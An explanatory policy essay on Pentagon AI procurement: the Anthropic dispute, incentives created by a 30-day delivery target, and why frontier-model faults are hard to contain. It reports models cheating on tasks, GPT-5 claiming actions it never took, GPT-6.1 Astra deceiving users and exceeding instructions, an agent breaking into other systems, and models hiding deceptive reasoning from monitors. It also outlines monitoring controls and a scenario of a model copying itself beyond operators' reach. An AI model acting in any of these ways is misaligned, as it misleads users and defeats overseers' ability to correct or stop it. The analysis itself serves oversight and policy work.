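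There is good evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank a model's answers, then trained the model to produce answers people preferred. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When given a text to work from, the trained models invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

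The training also took little computing power, for the largest model about 1.6 percent of what the original training of GPT-3 used. ChatGPT was developed from this method, so in that case work on making a model controllable probably brought it into routine use years earlier.

That result is four years old and came from models that could not act on their own. Answers that people like are also easier to sell, so the company had a commercial reason to pay for the training. Since then, alignment has not always improved along with capability. CNAS reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from 2025, were more capable than earlier models but cheated noticeably often on tasks, and that their successors were more capable still and misbehaved less. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* describes the model as the company's most aligned and much better at understanding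 what users want. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more persistent but less aligned.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a 2024 arrangement with Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

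Those terms conflicted with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, in which Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for suppliers that might help a foreign adversary.

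OpenAI published its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. The company accepted use of its model for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract and its control over the model's technical safeguards would prevent the model from being used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Central Command used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the same day, even though the Pentagon had just decided to remove Claude.

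Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. On 1 May the Pentagon expanded its list of suppliers for highly classified networks to eight companies, not including Anthropic. On 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with a restricted release, according to Semafor.

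The contract term on assurance that Nguyen and Horowitz see in Trump's June order concerns evidence that a model works as it should, which is separate from the question of which uses the supplier permits. A supplier could accept that term and still refuse some uses, or permit every lawful use without having that evidence.

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use their tools. In its view, a commander can't rely on software whose maker might object in the middle of an operation, and a company has no public mandate to set limits on national defence. Officials have also argued that US law and Pentagon policy already restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March that Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain because Anthropic trains its own policy preferences into the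 model.

Anthropic argued that no frontier model was yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, so the ban protected troops and civilians. It offered to work with the Pentagon to make models reliable enough. It objected to mass surveillance because AI can assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and it thought the law did not yet account for this. More reliable models would not resolve that objection, since more accurate surveillance could be more intrusive.

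The dispute was therefore mainly about limits on use and only partly about investment in reliability. CNAS traces it in part to different views of how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models. The two sides were perhaps closer on autonomous weapons than they sounded, because the Pentagon's own directive requires proof that these weapons work in realistic conditions. They disagreed over who should judge when a model was ready. An independent test with a published pass mark might have settled much of that question, but it would not have resolved the dispute over surveillance.

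The Pentagon used Claude for targeting, planning and analysis despite Anthropic's limits. The later break between the company and the Pentagon is more likely to have caused delay. Replacing a model on a classified network requires new security approvals and changes to software built around the old one, and ChatGPT needed months of security testing even for the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. Any such delay would be due to the break rather than to safety testing.

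### What a 30-day target rewards

The Pentagon's preference for suppliers that can deliver a new model within 30 days of its public release gives companies a reason to finish post-release work quickly, but it doesn't penalise testing before release. A company that needs 45 days for military tests could start them 15 days before release and meet the target without dropping any. It would need access to suitable military data and test facilities by then, and the Pentagon's shared test environment was still not in place in August.

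Without such access, a company has to shorten the tests or risk losing business. In an invented example, six more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious fault from 20 to 5 percent but make the company miss the target. Missing it would carry a 30 percent chance of losing a contract worth $200 million in profit, an expected loss of $60 million. If a fault would cost the company $100 million, the tests would save it an expected $15 million, so it would skip them, even if the fault also did $1 billion of harm to other people. The tests would make financial sense for the company only if a fault would cost it more than $400 million.

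The Pentagon could change this calculation by rewarding measured reliability as well as speed. It can easily check a delivery date, but it needs its own tests to find out how often a model is wrong. CNAS warns that agencies can't depend on developers' claims, and that badly designed checks can backfire. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If buyers reject any model whose reasoning looks deceptive, developers may train models to hide the intention, making it harder to detect.

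CNAS also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and a single flaw doesn't affect everything. The eight suppliers approved in May may make that possible. But having more suppliers also increases competition to meet the target, and it improves safety only if the Pentagon compares their models' errors.

The government has not always wanted faster releases. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A phased release also makes the 30-day target ambiguous, because the period could start when the first approved customers get the model or when everybody can use it, and those dates may be weeks apart.

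The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much the target depends on developers. If OpenAI had released the model in October, the Pentagon would have wanted it available to the military by the end of November. Unless military testers had found the same faults within 30 days, OpenAI's alignment tests would have been the last serious check. Jackson credits OpenAI for stopping the release but argues that a private company should not make such a decision alone. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

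### Frontier models compared with expendable drones

Ukraine can learn from an expendable drone's failures because pilots see most of them and each does limited harm. Faults in a frontier model are harder to see, partly because the model can report success when it has failed. CNAS cites tests on conversations typical of ordinary use in which GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, sometimes reported actions it had not taken.

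Automated monitors make such faults easier to detect. In August OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. If a serious alert might be real, staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work, and an agent could do a great deal in that hour. By November the system paused work automatically when a research model reached the internet, and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls protect OpenAI's own research, so a military that ran the model on a closed classified network would need similar monitors and cleared staff to respond to them.

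Harm from an AI agent is also harder to contain than harm from a faulty drone, which can usually damage only what is within its range. An agent with network access can break into other systems, as an OpenAI agent did in July. CNAS worries most about two cases. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer change it or switch it off. A model that writes training data for its successor might also pass on its faults, which could then recur in every later version.

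A company can withdraw a bad model from all its users within hours, whereas Ukraine can't easily collect and repair hundreds of thousands of defective drones. But reverting to an older version won't recover stolen data or reverse a strike. Learning by use therefore suits a frontier model that drafts reports for a clerk to correct much better than one that acts on a military network. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been especially unsuited to acting on a military network, because its deception could have hidden failures from users and its tendency to exceed instructions could have made those failures harder to contain.
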